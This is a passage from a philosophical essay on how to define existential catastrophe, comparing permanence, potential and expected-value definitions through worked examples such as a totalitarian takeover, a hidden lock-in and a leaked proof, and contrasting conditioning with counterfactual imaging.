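Bostrom's requirement that the destruction be permanent causes a separate problem. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example B, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and there is only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. They find it unclear whether this is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, and they find either answer strange. Denying that it is one seems wrong, because we have the same reasons to avoid this regime as any other existential catastrophe. But if we call it one and humanity does escape and recover, the loss wasn't permanent.

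Suppose the regime takes power in 2100 and falls in 2300, although its fall was very unlikely, and humanity then flourishes for a million years. If "permanent" means the loss never ends, the takeover wasn't an existential catastrophe, and people who called it one in 2150 were wrong even though they had reasoned well. If it means the loss can't end, the takeover wouldn't have been an existential catastrophe even if the regime had lasted forever, because escape was always possible. If it means the loss is very unlikely to end, the takeover was an existential catastrophe, and the loss counts as permanent even though humanity recovered from it.

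Bostrom's paper supports more than one of these meanings. He calls a future "irremediably" flawed if it can't feasibly be put right later, and one could argue that a 1% chance of escape isn't a feasible remedy. But he also describes a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technology that nobody uses, and says this would be an existential catastrophe "if not reversed". Whether that future counts as an existential catastrophe then depends on what happens afterwards.

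Ord's remark about a remote chance of recovery resolves Example B, since a takeover can count as an existential catastrophe even if escape is possible. The drawback is that humanity might recover potential that had supposedly been destroyed. This seems acceptable, because people have to decide how hard to resist a takeover before they can know how it will end.

"Permanent" can also be too strong a requirement when recovery is certain but very late. Torres points out in an IEET essay that a civilisation could be crippled for millions or even billions of years and then recover, so the damage wouldn't be permanent. Suppose humanity has a billion years ahead of it and a regime controls the first 990 million. The regime lasts for 99% of humanity's future but doesn't meet the definition, because it ends. Counting the lost years themselves as permanent damage wouldn't help, because lost years never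 come back after any loss, including the Second World War, and the requirement would no longer exclude anything. A more sensible requirement is that the damage should last for nearly all of the future that humanity would otherwise have had.

### Potential that nobody uses

Humanity could also keep its potential and never use it. Imagine a free and peaceful civilisation that lasts for a billion years. It has the technology to give everyone a wonderful life, but spends most of its resources on contests for status. Any generation could change this, but none does. By the end, the civilisation has achieved perhaps 5% of what it could have, although nothing ever destroyed its potential.

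Bostrom's 2013 paper defines existential risk in two ways that he treats as equivalent, but they classify this case differently. The official definition requires the destruction of potential, which hasn't happened here. But he later writes that an existential risk threatens the "permanent and drastic failure of that life to realize its potential", and this civilisation does fail in that way. He also describes "unconsummated realization", in which humanity develops mature technology but doesn't put it to good use. That category doesn't cover this case, because it requires a flaw that can't feasibly be corrected, and this civilisation could reform at any time.

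Convergence Analysis treats unused potential as distinct from existential catastrophe. *“Disappointing Futures” Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* also separates the two, and argues that a disappointing future, one that leaves potential unused, would be nearly as bad as an existential catastrophe, or possibly worse. Its examples include never leaving the solar system and allowing wild animals to continue suffering. It also cites a survey of quantitative predictions in which disappointing futures appear about as likely as existential catastrophes. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that avoiding near-term catastrophes isn't enough, because we could survive and still fall far short of what is possible.

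No event causes this loss under any of the three readings of potential. If potential is the best future still possible, or what humanity could do at its best, it shrinks gradually over the years rather than at a particular moment. If potential is expected value and the waste was always predictable, potential was low from the start, so there was little to lose.

That may be the right result for a definition of catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's definition compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so failing to make some enormous improvement counts as a catastrophe. They find it more natural to talk about events than non-events. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, it would be odd to call this an existential catastrophe lasting billions of years.

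If we count unused potential, some very good futures would also be existential catastrophes. Bostrom calls a future "dismally" flawed if it achieves only a small part of the value it could have had. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1,000,000 units, carrying on as we are now would be worth 100, and we end up with 50,000. This future is 500 times as good as carrying on, but only 5% as good as the best. If its people couldn't feasibly improve it, it would count as a flawed realization. One of Bostrom's examples of a flawed realization is a future that has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial ingredient.

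### Whose ideal of the future?

Some critics object that "potential" stands for one group's idea of a good future. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom tied the word to posthumanity, so one of his four categories covered futures in which human life continues but never becomes posthuman. In 2013 he instead used "technological maturity", meaning capabilities that give close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a society that lives sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress in the same class of worst outcomes as extinction in a nuclear war. They expect many people to find this unintuitive.

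Torres argues that people disagree about what potential is, and that no facts could settle the matter. For a transhumanist, humanity fulfils its potential by becoming posthuman and ever more productive. An anarcho-primitivist might say that life will reach its full potential only when people go back to hunting and gathering.

Torres's IEET essay also describes a future that does well by the transhumanist's standard but still looks terrible. Someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a computer, and copies of that mind develop into superintelligent beings who share its beliefs. They destroy humanity, settle the cosmos and live happily. These beings are intelligent, originated on Earth and achieve an enormous amount, so on Bostrom's wording no existential catastrophe has occurred. Torres tentatively suggests defining the catastrophe by what happens to the current population, or to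 any future population we care about.

One reply is that these definitions refer to whatever is in fact valuable, not to any particular ideal. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" in their definition means whatever we care about and want in the world, and that "desirable future development" has the same role in Bostrom's. The transhumanist and the primitivist can then share a definition while disagreeing about which events meet it. Bostrom compares the concept of existential risk with that of democracy. A jar of sterile pebbles clearly isn't a democracy, but some harder cases can't be decided without taking a position on values.

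What we want, though, is different from what is valuable. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, he says, we could still choose a dismally flawed future that looked like the best one at the time. That could hardly be a mistake if value were simply whatever we want now. It makes sense to call it one only if people can be wrong about what is valuable, or if "what we want" means what we would want after much more thought.

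The reply also doesn't work for Bostrom's classification. He says its first two categories, extinction and permanent stagnation, are purely descriptive, so a society that never reaches technological maturity counts as stagnant however good its people's lives are. If the primitivist is right about what is valuable, such a society could fulfil all its potential for desirable development and still count as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's list. Ord's one-line definition doesn't have this problem, but Cremer and Kemp complain that his book treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe and never explains why humanity's potential should depend on farming.

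Cremer and Kemp also doubt that anyone can use the definition without first settling what humanity's potential is. Ord proposes that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a low level and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp ask how we could know that the risk was low before we knew what was at risk. They concede a partial answer, which is that we can agree to prevent some catastrophes without agreeing on an ideal. Almost nobody wants to live in a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could remove many plausibly good futures at once.

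That answer works less well when preventing one danger increases another, as with the treaty that lowered the risk of extinction but made a permanent tyranny more likely. People deciding whether to accept such a treaty have to judge how bad the tyranny would be. Cremer and Kemp give Bostrom's definition some credit for making its values explicit, since readers who don't share those values can take them into account.

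So the reply answers the objection that Ord's definition builds in one ideal, but anyone who estimates an existential risk still has to supply one. Replacing "potential" with "expected value" doesn't change this, because someone still has to say which futures are valuable.

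## What goes wrong if the catastrophe is a loss of expected value?

If "potential" is best read as expected value, we could define existential catastrophe directly in terms of value. We would then have to choose whether to judge an event by the value it actually destroys or by the loss one would expect from it.

Greaves considers an after-the-fact definition, on which an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. On this definition, people living through a takeover can't be sure whether it is one. The takeover is an existential catastrophe if the regime lasts, but not if the regime collapses after ten years and humanity flourishes. In the escape case, where the dictatorship has a 1% chance of ever falling, the takeover has about a 99% chance of being an existential catastrophe. People can still plan with this definition,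 because existential risk is a chance, and they can estimate the chance that a takeover would do lasting damage before they know whether it will.

### The kind act that leads to tyranny

The after-the-fact definition also covers events that nobody would call catastrophes. In an example from Greaves, you help somebody cross the road, which slightly changes the timing of that person's day and then of other people's days. Who is conceived depends on exact timing, so these changes eventually affect which people are born. By bad luck, the result a century later is a permanent totalitarian takeover. Under this definition, your act was an existential catastrophe because it brought about the loss of most of the future's value.

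Greaves finds this only "arguably a little strange", and thinks it might be the right result. It doesn't lead to bad decisions, because refusing to help was just as likely to end in tyranny, and nobody had reason to spend money preventing the act. Still, it seems more natural to say that a harmless act caused a catastrophe in a way nobody could have predicted.

One possible repair is to count only the harm that is part of the event itself. The Boxing Day tsunami of 2004 would still be a catastrophe, since the deaths are part of what we mean by "the tsunami", but crossing the road would not be, because nothing bad happens while you are crossing. Greaves rejects this repair because it would also exclude the clearest existential catastrophes, which do most of their damage later. Even if everyone died today, nearly all of the loss would lie in the future. She isn't sure the repair works for ordinary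 disasters either, since the harm that COVID-19 did to education and the economy seems relevant to how bad the pandemic was.

A better fix is to count only losses that follow predictably from the event, or that would still have followed in slightly different circumstances. This excludes the road crossing but still counts the takeover. But counting only predictable losses is close to judging events by expected value, and Greaves suggests that it may be more natural to define existential catastrophe by expected value directly.

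### The expected-value definition

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed that an event is an existential catastrophe if it leads to "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Greaves specifies that the expected value must be that of humanity's future. Suppose that a distant alien civilisation has a future worth 10,000 units whatever happens to us, and that our own future is worth 100. Human extinction would then destroy only about 1% of all expected value, so without her addition it wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe.

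On her definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it lowers expected value by more than α times the amount by which immediate, painless extinction would lower it. In symbols:

V<sub>before</sub> − V<sub>after</sub> > α × (V<sub>before</sub> − V<sub>extinct</sub>)

In the escape case, suppose a free future was certain before the takeover and worth 100 units, while tyranny and extinction are both worth 0. The takeover leaves a 1% chance of freedom, so expected value falls from 100 to 1. The loss is 99 of the 100 units at stake, so the takeover counts whether α is 50% or 90%. The aliens make no difference, because their 10,000 units appear in every term and cancel out. For the same reason, people who use the formula don't have to agree on which futures are worth zero.

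The takeover remains an existential catastrophe even if the regime later falls, because the expected loss at the time was just as large. The road crossing no longer counts, because as far as anyone could tell, it was as likely to prevent a tyranny as to cause one, so it didn't lower expected value.

The formula doesn't specify whose probabilities to use. It also doesn't require the loss to last, so even a brief episode of torture could count as an existential catastrophe if the number of victims were astronomical. Some cases remain problematic even when the probabilities are clear and the loss is permanent.

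### Near misses

A large enough risk of extinction is itself an existential catastrophe on this definition, even if everyone survives. When users of the online forum LessWrong discussed Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, one asked for past examples of existential catastrophes. A commenter proposed the prehistoric eruption of the Toba supervolcano, which on a disputed account left only about a thousand breeding pairs of humans. Someone else doubted that Toba had destroyed most expected value, given that humanity recovered. The reply was that if the eruption gave humanity a high probability of extinction, it destroyed an equally high proportion of expected value at the time.

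That answer is correct, but it makes the definition seem less like a definition of catastrophe. Suppose a government switches on a doomsday device that has a 60% chance of killing everyone, and the device doesn't go off. Switching it on cut expected value from 100 units to 40, so with α at 50% it was an existential catastrophe. But nobody was hurt, and most people would say that humanity had narrowly avoided a catastrophe.

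The choice of definition also affects estimates of existential risk. If there is a 10% chance that the government will switch the device on, the existential risk from it is 10% on the before-the-fact definition and 6% on the after-the-fact one. Raising α to 90% would exclude this device but still include one with a 95% chance of going off.

### Losing the last chance

Suppose the regime in the escape case finds and kills the only people who could have overthrown it. The chance of escape drops from 1% to 0%, and expected value drops from 1 unit to 0. Because all the remaining expected value is lost, the killings count as an existential catastrophe whatever the value of α. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that this makes two existential catastrophes. However, the killings destroy only 1% of the expected value that existed before the takeover, which destroyed the other 99%.

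In *How would you define "existential risk"?*, Linch (2021) asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum for alternatives to Bostrom's definition. One of them, Zach Stein-Perlman, objected to measuring the loss as a fraction of expected value or potential. If an earlier catastrophe has already reduced expected value to almost nothing, a later event could reduce it to zero without being an existential catastrophe.

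The number of catastrophes can also grow without limit. If the chance of escape falls from 1% to 0.1%, then to 0.01%, and so on, each step destroys 90% of the remaining expected value. With α at 50%, each step is another existential catastrophe, but together they can't destroy more than 1 unit of expected value.

The formula fails if the takeover makes the future worse than extinction. Suppose life under the regime is worth −50 units. Extinction would then raise expected value by 50, which is a loss of −50, so with α at 50% the right-hand side of the formula is −25. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −25, so under the formula it is an existential catastrophe. So is a reform that improves the future from −50 to −30, because its loss is −20. The formula therefore needs an extra condition, such as that the future is still better than extinction when the event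 happens.

One way to deal with repeated catastrophes is to measure every loss against what was at stake before the first one, which was 100 units here. Losing the last chance of escape is then a loss of only 1%, which is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. But if a plague killed all the regime's subjects, that would also be a loss of 1 unit out of 100, so human extinction wouldn't count either.

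Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's rule, extinction counts as an existential catastrophe as long as the future is better than extinction. The rule also makes sense from the point of view of the regime's subjects, who have only the 1% chance left to protect. These seem good reasons to keep it, provided that nobody assumes two events are equally bad just because both are called existential catastrophes.

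Stein-Perlman suggested that a precise definition would look more like a fall in expected value of at least one standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. He didn't think this precision would be useful. With a 1% chance of 100 units and a 99% chance of 0, the expected value is 1 unit and the standard deviation is about 10, so even losing all the expected value wouldn't count as a catastrophe under this definition.

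This test can also exclude extinction. If humanity has a 40% chance of a future worth 100 units and otherwise gets 0, the expected value is 40 and the standard deviation is about 49. Extinction would lower the expected value by 40 units, which is less than one standard deviation. If the only possible futures are a good one and one worth 0, extinction fails the test whenever the good one has a probability below 50%.

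### Unlikely upsides

Expected value gave a sensible answer when humanity lost a 1 in 1,000 chance of a paradise ten times as good as the likely future, because the loss was less than 1% of the total. The answer changes if the paradise is good enough. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a future worth 1,000,000 units, and that the future will otherwise be worth 100. The expected value is

0.001 × 1,000,000 + 0.999 × 100 = 1,099.9.

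Now suppose something rules out the vast future, and humanity is certain to get the 100. Expected value has fallen by about 91%, which is enough to count as an existential catastrophe even with α at 90%, but the likely future is as good as it was before.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report raised this kind of case and doubted it was a catastrophe. Another commenter replied that this is exactly what Bostrom has in mind. They argued that much of our expected value depends on a small chance of settling the galaxy and beyond, so an event that prevented this would be a catastrophe. They added that we normally want to count getting stuck on a path without further progress as a catastrophe, even if billions of people have good lives on it.

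Bostrom's arithmetic supports this reply. He estimates that a future in which minds run on computers would contain at least 10<sup>52</sup> lives of ordinary length. He points out that this figure would dominate the calculation even if it had only a 1% chance of being correct, because that would still give 10<sup>50</sup> expected lives. An event that ruled out this future but left room for 10<sup>16</sup> lives on Earth would destroy practically all of the expected value.

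But the 1% allows for error in the estimate, and it doesn't mean that humanity will probably stay on Earth. If we would otherwise probably have settled the galaxy, an event that stops us makes the likely future much worse, so it is easier to accept as a catastrophe. The difficult case is one where we would almost certainly never have had the vast future anyway.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives. According to common-sense intuition, we should not give up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good that future would be.

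Expected value can conflict with this intuition. If the utopia is worth 100 units and the better future 1,000,000, the gamble has an expected value of 1,000, so replacing the guaranteed utopia with the gamble would raise expected value tenfold. If humanity already faced the gamble and someone found a way to guarantee the utopia instead, expected value would fall by 90%. With α at 50%, that change would count as an existential catastrophe, even though it would save humanity from almost certain extinction.

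One response is to give up expected value. Greaves allows for this, since she says anyone who prefers another theory of decisions under uncertainty can use its measure of value in her definition. However, Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues against denying that a tiny chance of something vastly better can outweigh the certainty of something moderately good. Those who always deny this must give up either a weak principle about trade-offs or the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. So it isn't clear that we should give up expected value to keep the intuition about the utopia.

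Even if Wilkinson is right about which option is better, the loss of a remote chance may still not be a catastrophe. In Linch's forum discussion, William Kiely argued that if a future is astronomically good, it feels wrong to say that an existential catastrophe happened before all the good things in it. Kiely proposed a fixed threshold: no existential catastrophe has occurred as long as the world can still reach a certain level of value. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* uses the category more broadly and would include lock-ins that leave us with worlds less than 10% as good as we could otherwise have had.

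Kiely's threshold is so high that even the common-sense utopia, if it lasted for a billion years, would fall far short of it. His unit is roughly one year in the life of one of the billion happiest people of 2020, and an astronomically good future has to be worth more than 10<sup>30</sup> of these units. The utopia would contain 10<sup>20</sup> years of life. Even if each of those years were worth a thousand units, the total would be ten million times too small. A lower threshold would fix this, but "can still reach" ignores how likely the good future is, which is also the fault in the best-case reading of potential.

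The definition can also miss a catastrophe when there is a small chance of a vastly better future. Suppose again that there is a 0.1% chance of a future worth 1,000,000 and that the future will otherwise be worth 100. A regime then takes over and makes the likely future worthless, but doesn't change the chance of the vast one. Expected value falls from 1,099.9 to 1,000, or by about 9%, so the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe on either threshold, even though humanity now has a 99.9% chance of permanent tyranny.

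People do look for remote sources of enormous value. *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, for example, explores whether some of these sources might be worth much more than anything we could gain by using the resources of our own universe. The more expected value one assigns to such possibilities, the less a tyranny over everything else will matter, unless the tyranny also removes those possibilities.

### When the expected value is infinite

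In *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, Anders Sandberg points out that expected value could be infinite or undefined, in which case the definition could not measure the loss. Suppose the future is worth 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If a war halves all these probabilities, leaving a 1/2 chance of extinction, each possibility adds half a unit and the total is still infinite. The war has clearly done great damage, but the fraction of expected value it destroyed is undefined.

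Sandberg suggests comparing the whole range of outcomes instead of the averages. After the war, humanity is less likely to reach any given level of value. This is called stochastic dominance. It shows that the war made things worse, but not by how much. An event that reduced each probability by a millionth would also meet this condition, so the definition would still need a way to distinguish that event from the war.

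Expected value could be undefined even in a finite universe. Forethought considers someone who is unsure how much better the best use of resources is than most other uses. It might be a thousand times better, or a hundred thousand times, or ten billion times. On some methods of comparing moral theories, the expected value is undefined if this person's confidence in the larger multiples falls more slowly than the stakes rise. Forethought takes this as a sign that those methods give too much weight to extreme views.

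### Existential hope

An event can also make expected value much higher. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe" and the chance of one "existential hope". J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn near the end of many fairy tales, adding the Greek prefix for "good" to "catastrophe" in its old sense of a sudden turn.

The expected-value definition gives a natural description of an escape after a takeover. Expected value fell from 100 units to 1 when the regime took power, and rose back to 100 when its subjects overthrew it. The takeover was an existential catastrophe, and the overthrow was an existential eucatastrophe that reversed it. As Greaves notes, this explains why avoiding the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice given what people knew at the time, even though it did much less harm than they expected.

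Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the Earth has probably had at least one eucatastrophe, the origin of life. The rise of multicellular life and of intelligence may have been others, if they weren't inevitable. More generally, they count getting past any "great filter", a step that life was unlikely to get through, as a eucatastrophe. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a plausible past example, and the settlement of space and "friendly" advanced AI as possible future ones.

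Greaves counts a gain in expected value as an existential eucatastrophe if it is comparable to or greater than the existing expected value of humanity's future. When little expected value remains, a small gain is enough. If the regime's subjects raise their chance of escape from 1% to 2%, they double expected value, so this counts as an existential eucatastrophe even though they will almost certainly never be free. She mentions a stricter version that would exclude this case by requiring the gain to be many times the existing value.

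Even a permanent tyranny can be a eucatastrophe under this definition. Suppose a plague is certain to kill everyone within a year, so humanity's future is worth only 1 unit. A dictator stops the plague and sets up a permanent regime worth 20. The takeover raises expected value twentyfold, so it is an existential eucatastrophe. Bostrom instead says an existential catastrophe can be beneficial if it prevents a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. His description is closer to ordinary speech, because it lets us call the tyranny a catastrophe and still prefer it to extinction.

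### When reducing risk and raising hope are the same thing

Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that some people reduce existential risk by trying to prevent specific threats, while others increase existential hope by trying to make the world ready for whatever comes. Greaves finds the link between this preparation and existential hope obscure. If what comes is another danger of existential catastrophe, preparing for it is an indirect way of reducing existential risk.

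In the forum post *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gives examples of this overlap. One is government that plans further ahead, which might be valuable mainly because it would reduce later existential risk. Another is a change in values that makes it normal to care about avoiding suffering, which might greatly reduce the chance of vast suffering later.

Greaves uses a simple model to show when the two aims coincide. Something may or may not come true, and the future is much better if it does. Without it, the future is still much better than extinction. For example, suppose the future is worth 100 units if humanity settles space, 10 if it never does, and 0 if it goes extinct at once. How much expected value changes depends on how likely settlement was to begin with:

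| Chance of settling space | Expected value | Change if humanity settles space | Change if it never does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 55 | +45 (82%) | −45 (82%) |
| 99% | 99.1 | +0.9 (1%) | −89.1 (90%) |
| 1% | 10.9 | +89.1 (817%) | −0.9 (8%) |

With α at 50%, settling space and never settling it would each change expected value by a large amount compared with the existing expected value, so settling would be an existential eucatastrophe and never settling would be an existential catastrophe. Anyone who makes settlement more likely therefore both reduces existential risk and raises existential hope.

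If settlement is 99% likely, it is close to the status quo, so achieving it would add very little expected value, while failure would be a huge loss. Making settlement more likely then only reduces existential risk. If settlement is 1% likely, making it more likely only raises existential hope, because success would multiply expected value by about nine and failure is what everyone already expected.

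Success and failure also differ in a way that doesn't depend on the numbers. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event with a date. Greaves thinks it natural to say that never founding one isn't an event, so settling space could be an existential eucatastrophe without the failure to settle it being an existential catastrophe.

She allows that an event could still be an existential catastrophe if it made settlement much less likely. Suppose debris from a war in orbit cuts the chance of settlement from 50% to 1%. Expected value falls from 55 units to 10.9, a loss of about 80%, so the war counts if α is 50%. If humanity had the same 50% chance but never tried, it would end up with the same 10 units as a civilisation trapped by debris, but there might be no event to call the catastrophe.

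## Whose probabilities count, and can bad news be a catastrophe?

Expected value depends on probabilities, and people with different information assign different ones. This matters a great deal in the hidden lock-in case, which Greaves describes. A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for most people. Its subjects organise a resistance and hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But the regime has powerful AI technology that makes it permanent, and only its inner circle knows this. The subjects may go on hoping until humanity dies out, and their hope is reasonable given what they know.

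Suppose the future is worth 50 units if the regime can still fall and 0 if it is permanent, and the subjects' evidence supports a 20% probability that it is permanent. For them, the expected value is 0.8 × 50 = 40 units. For the inner circle, who know the regime is permanent, it is 0. Then somebody leaks proof of this, and the subjects' expected value falls to 0 too. Most people would say that the catastrophe happened when the regime took power, and that the leak only revealed it. A definition based on expected value is hard to reconcile with this answer.

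### Moods and evidence

One option is to use a person's actual degree of confidence, which philosophers call a credence. An event would then count as an existential catastrophe if it made that person much more pessimistic about humanity's prospects, even for no good reason. Greaves points out that a bad day, or a tingle in the little finger, might do this.

She therefore turns to evidential probability, which is how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, regardless of what anyone feels. It is roughly the confidence a rational person with exactly that evidence would have. A tingling finger is not evidence about the future of humanity, so it doesn't change these probabilities.

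Bostrom similarly describes probability as the credence of an ideally reasonable observer who has the evidence now available. In this sense, a cave is unsafe if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, even if the cave is empty. He also mentions that Robert Oppenheimer ordered a study before the first atomic bomb test of whether the explosion could start a chain reaction in the Earth's atmosphere. We now know that the test would not have done this. But until someone had done the calculation, the evidence left the possibility open, so there was an existential risk in the sense that matters for deciding whether to go ahead.

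The drawback is that evidence differs from person to person and changes over time. Greaves accepts that an event can therefore be an existential catastrophe relative to one person's evidence and not relative to another's. She leaves open whether to use the speaker's evidence or humanity's as a whole. If the same evidence allows rational people to reach different probabilities, whether an event is an existential catastrophe may also be partly indeterminate.

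Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the ways civilisation could realistically develop. Carlsmith raises a related difficulty in a footnote. If the definition uses my own probabilities, then asking how likely an event is to be a catastrophe means asking how confident I am about my own confidence. Carlsmith suggests we would want a more demanding standard, such as what I would believe after thinking about the question for six months, but doesn't settle on one.

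### Why we can't just watch beliefs change

The definition also says that the event "brings about" a loss of expected value. Greaves shows that comparing an observer's probabilities before and after the event doesn't work as a test of this, even with evidential probabilities.

Human extinction is the clearest existential catastrophe, but it kills the observer, so there are no later probabilities to compare with the earlier ones. In the hidden lock-in case, the takeover doesn't qualify as a catastrophe under the test, because the subjects still have good reason to expect a recovery. The leak qualifies instead, since that is when their expectations collapse.

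### The bad-news objection

LessWrong users raised this problem in 2015 while discussing Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report. One imagined people learning that a comet would almost certainly hit the Earth unless they acted. If expected value depends on what we know, then learning about the comet is itself a catastrophic event, which we should avoid. Another drew the absurd conclusion that we should keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks. A third objected that no value had been lost, since people had only revised their estimate of it.

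Carlsmith makes the same objection using the example of learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought. If most of the future's expected value came from settling distant galaxies, and astronomers found that we could reach only a hundredth as many as we had thought, expected value might fall by nearly 99%, even though the galaxies themselves hadn't changed.

The report tried to prevent this with one sentence saying that its probabilities are "objective". In the LessWrong discussion, one of its authors explained that the word was meant to stop such discoveries from counting as catastrophes. Asked where objective probabilities come from, he suggested something like the average of the probabilities that many hypothetical observers would assign. The questioner couldn't see how averaging subjective opinions would produce anything objective. The author then proposed that, to define existential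 risk, we could just imagine an outside observer who is "well-informed but not perfectly informed".

Zach Stein-Perlman suggested much the same thing in Linch's 2021 forum discussion. His imaginary observer is smart and knows a lot, so changes in what we know don't count as catastrophes. But the observer can't know enough to predict the whole future, because then nothing would ever change its expectations.

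This handles the hidden lock-in case if the observer knows about the regime's technology. Such an observer would lose hope at the takeover and learn nothing from the leak. But we have to decide what the observer knows, and the only guidance is that the observer should know more than we do but not everything.

Another reply on LessWrong was that we should judge past expected values by what we know now. After the leak, we can see that the future had been worth almost nothing since the takeover, so the leak didn't make it worse. But if the regime in the escape case happened to fall, we would conclude in hindsight that the takeover had destroyed very little, just as we would under the after-the-fact definition. To avoid this, we would have to use what we later learned about how things stood at the time, such as what technology the regime had, while ignoring how chance events turned out.

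### Conditioning

Greaves suggests that we take the probabilities that somebody's evidence supports at one moment, suppose that the event happens, and calculate how the probabilities change. This doesn't require following anyone's beliefs through time, so it works even if nobody notices or survives the event.

The standard way to do this is conditioning. We discard every possibility in which the event doesn't happen and scale up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 100%. If the event is human extinction, we discard every future with survivors, so expected value falls to zero and extinction counts as a catastrophe, as it should.

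Now apply this to the leak. Suppose that if the regime really is permanent, there is a 50% chance that proof will surface. If it isn't permanent, there is still a 1% chance that something will surface that looks just like proof, perhaps because the regime forged it to discourage the resistance. The probability that apparent proof surfaces is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108.

The regime is permanent in 10 of these 10.8 percentage points and can still fall in the other 0.8. So if apparent proof surfaces, the chance that the regime can still fall is 0.008 / 0.108, or about 7.4%. Expected value drops from 40 units to about 3.7, a loss of about 91%. The leak is therefore an existential catastrophe even if we set α, the fraction that has to be lost, at 90%.

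Greaves would prefer to call the leak evidence of a catastrophe, but she thinks one could reasonably accept this result. It needn't lead anyone to waste resources, she argues, because we probably can't make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. In this example, if no proof surfaces, the chance that the regime is permanent falls to about 11%, and expected value rises to about 44.4 units. Weighted by their probabilities, 3.7 and 44.4 average 40, the expected value before any news. If the subjects agree to destroy any proof before reading it, they will never get the bad news, but its absence will no longer reassure them, and expected value will stay at 40.

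This defence works for people who maximise expected value, but not for those who follow Bostrom's maxipok rule and try to make an existential catastrophe as unlikely as possible. If the leak counts as a catastrophe, the subjects face a 10.8% chance of one, and they can reduce it to zero by agreeing never to look. Under the rule, they should therefore stay ignorant, although this doesn't help them escape. That seems a good reason to want a definition on which the leak doesn't count.

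### Signs and causes

The leak is a sign that things are terrible, but it doesn't make them terrible. Philosophers of rational choice know this distinction from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it, you can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

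Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If we condition on your choice, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking only the opaque box and about $11,000 for taking both. But the prediction has already been made, so taking one box is good news about what the predictor did but can't change what is in the box. Whether or not the million is there, you get $1,000 more if you take both boxes than if you take only the opaque one.

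In 1972, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested a calculation that instead favors taking both boxes. It uses the probability that the million would be there if you took one box. Since your choice doesn't affect the prediction, this is just the probability that the million is already there, whichever choice you make. If that probability is 50%, taking one box has an expected payoff of $500,000, and taking both has one of $501,000.

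Greaves extends this idea to whole probability distributions with an operation called counterfactual imaging. Conditioning on an event discards the possibilities in which it doesn't happen. Imaging instead moves the probability of each of those possibilities to what would have resulted if the event had happened. If there are several possible results, the probability is divided among them according to their chances. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow similarly describes an imaging function that takes a possible world and returns the probabilities of what would follow from an act in that world.

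The two operations give very different answers for the leak:

| Possibility | Before | Conditioning on the leak | Imaging on the leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regime permanent, proof surfaces | 10% | 92.6% | 20% |
| Regime permanent, no proof | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Regime not permanent, false proof surfaces | 0.8% | 7.4% | 80% |
| Regime not permanent, no proof | 79.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected value | 40 | 3.7 | 40 |

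When we image on the leak, each world without a leak becomes a world with one, but nothing else about the regime changes, including whether it is permanent or fragile. Expected value stays at 40 units, so the leak isn't an existential catastrophe.

Imaging keeps the past fixed and follows only what the event would cause. Greaves uses this to answer the objection that if proof surfaced, the regime would probably be permanent. That is a "backtracking" conditional, which reasons backwards from the evidence to its cause. Pushing down a barometer's needle, for example, doesn't cause a storm, even though a falling barometer is a sign that one is coming.

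The last column of the table separates the effects of the leak from the information it reveals. That is why it gives an 80% probability that the proof is false, even though nobody who read the leaked documents should believe that.

Imaging does count any real effects of the news. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an undetected comet is about to kill everyone, that nobody is likely to find it in time, and that the future is otherwise worth 100 units. Expected value is 99. If astronomers found the comet, engineers would have a 40% chance of deflecting it. Conditioning on a genuine discovery cuts expected value to 40, a loss of about 60%. Imaging on an announcement by the astronomers keeps the 99% chance that there is no comet, in which case the announcement is a false alarm and does almost no harm. In the other 1% of cases, the warning gives people a 40% chance of survival, so expected value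 rises slightly, to 99.4. This seems right, since an early warning is useful.

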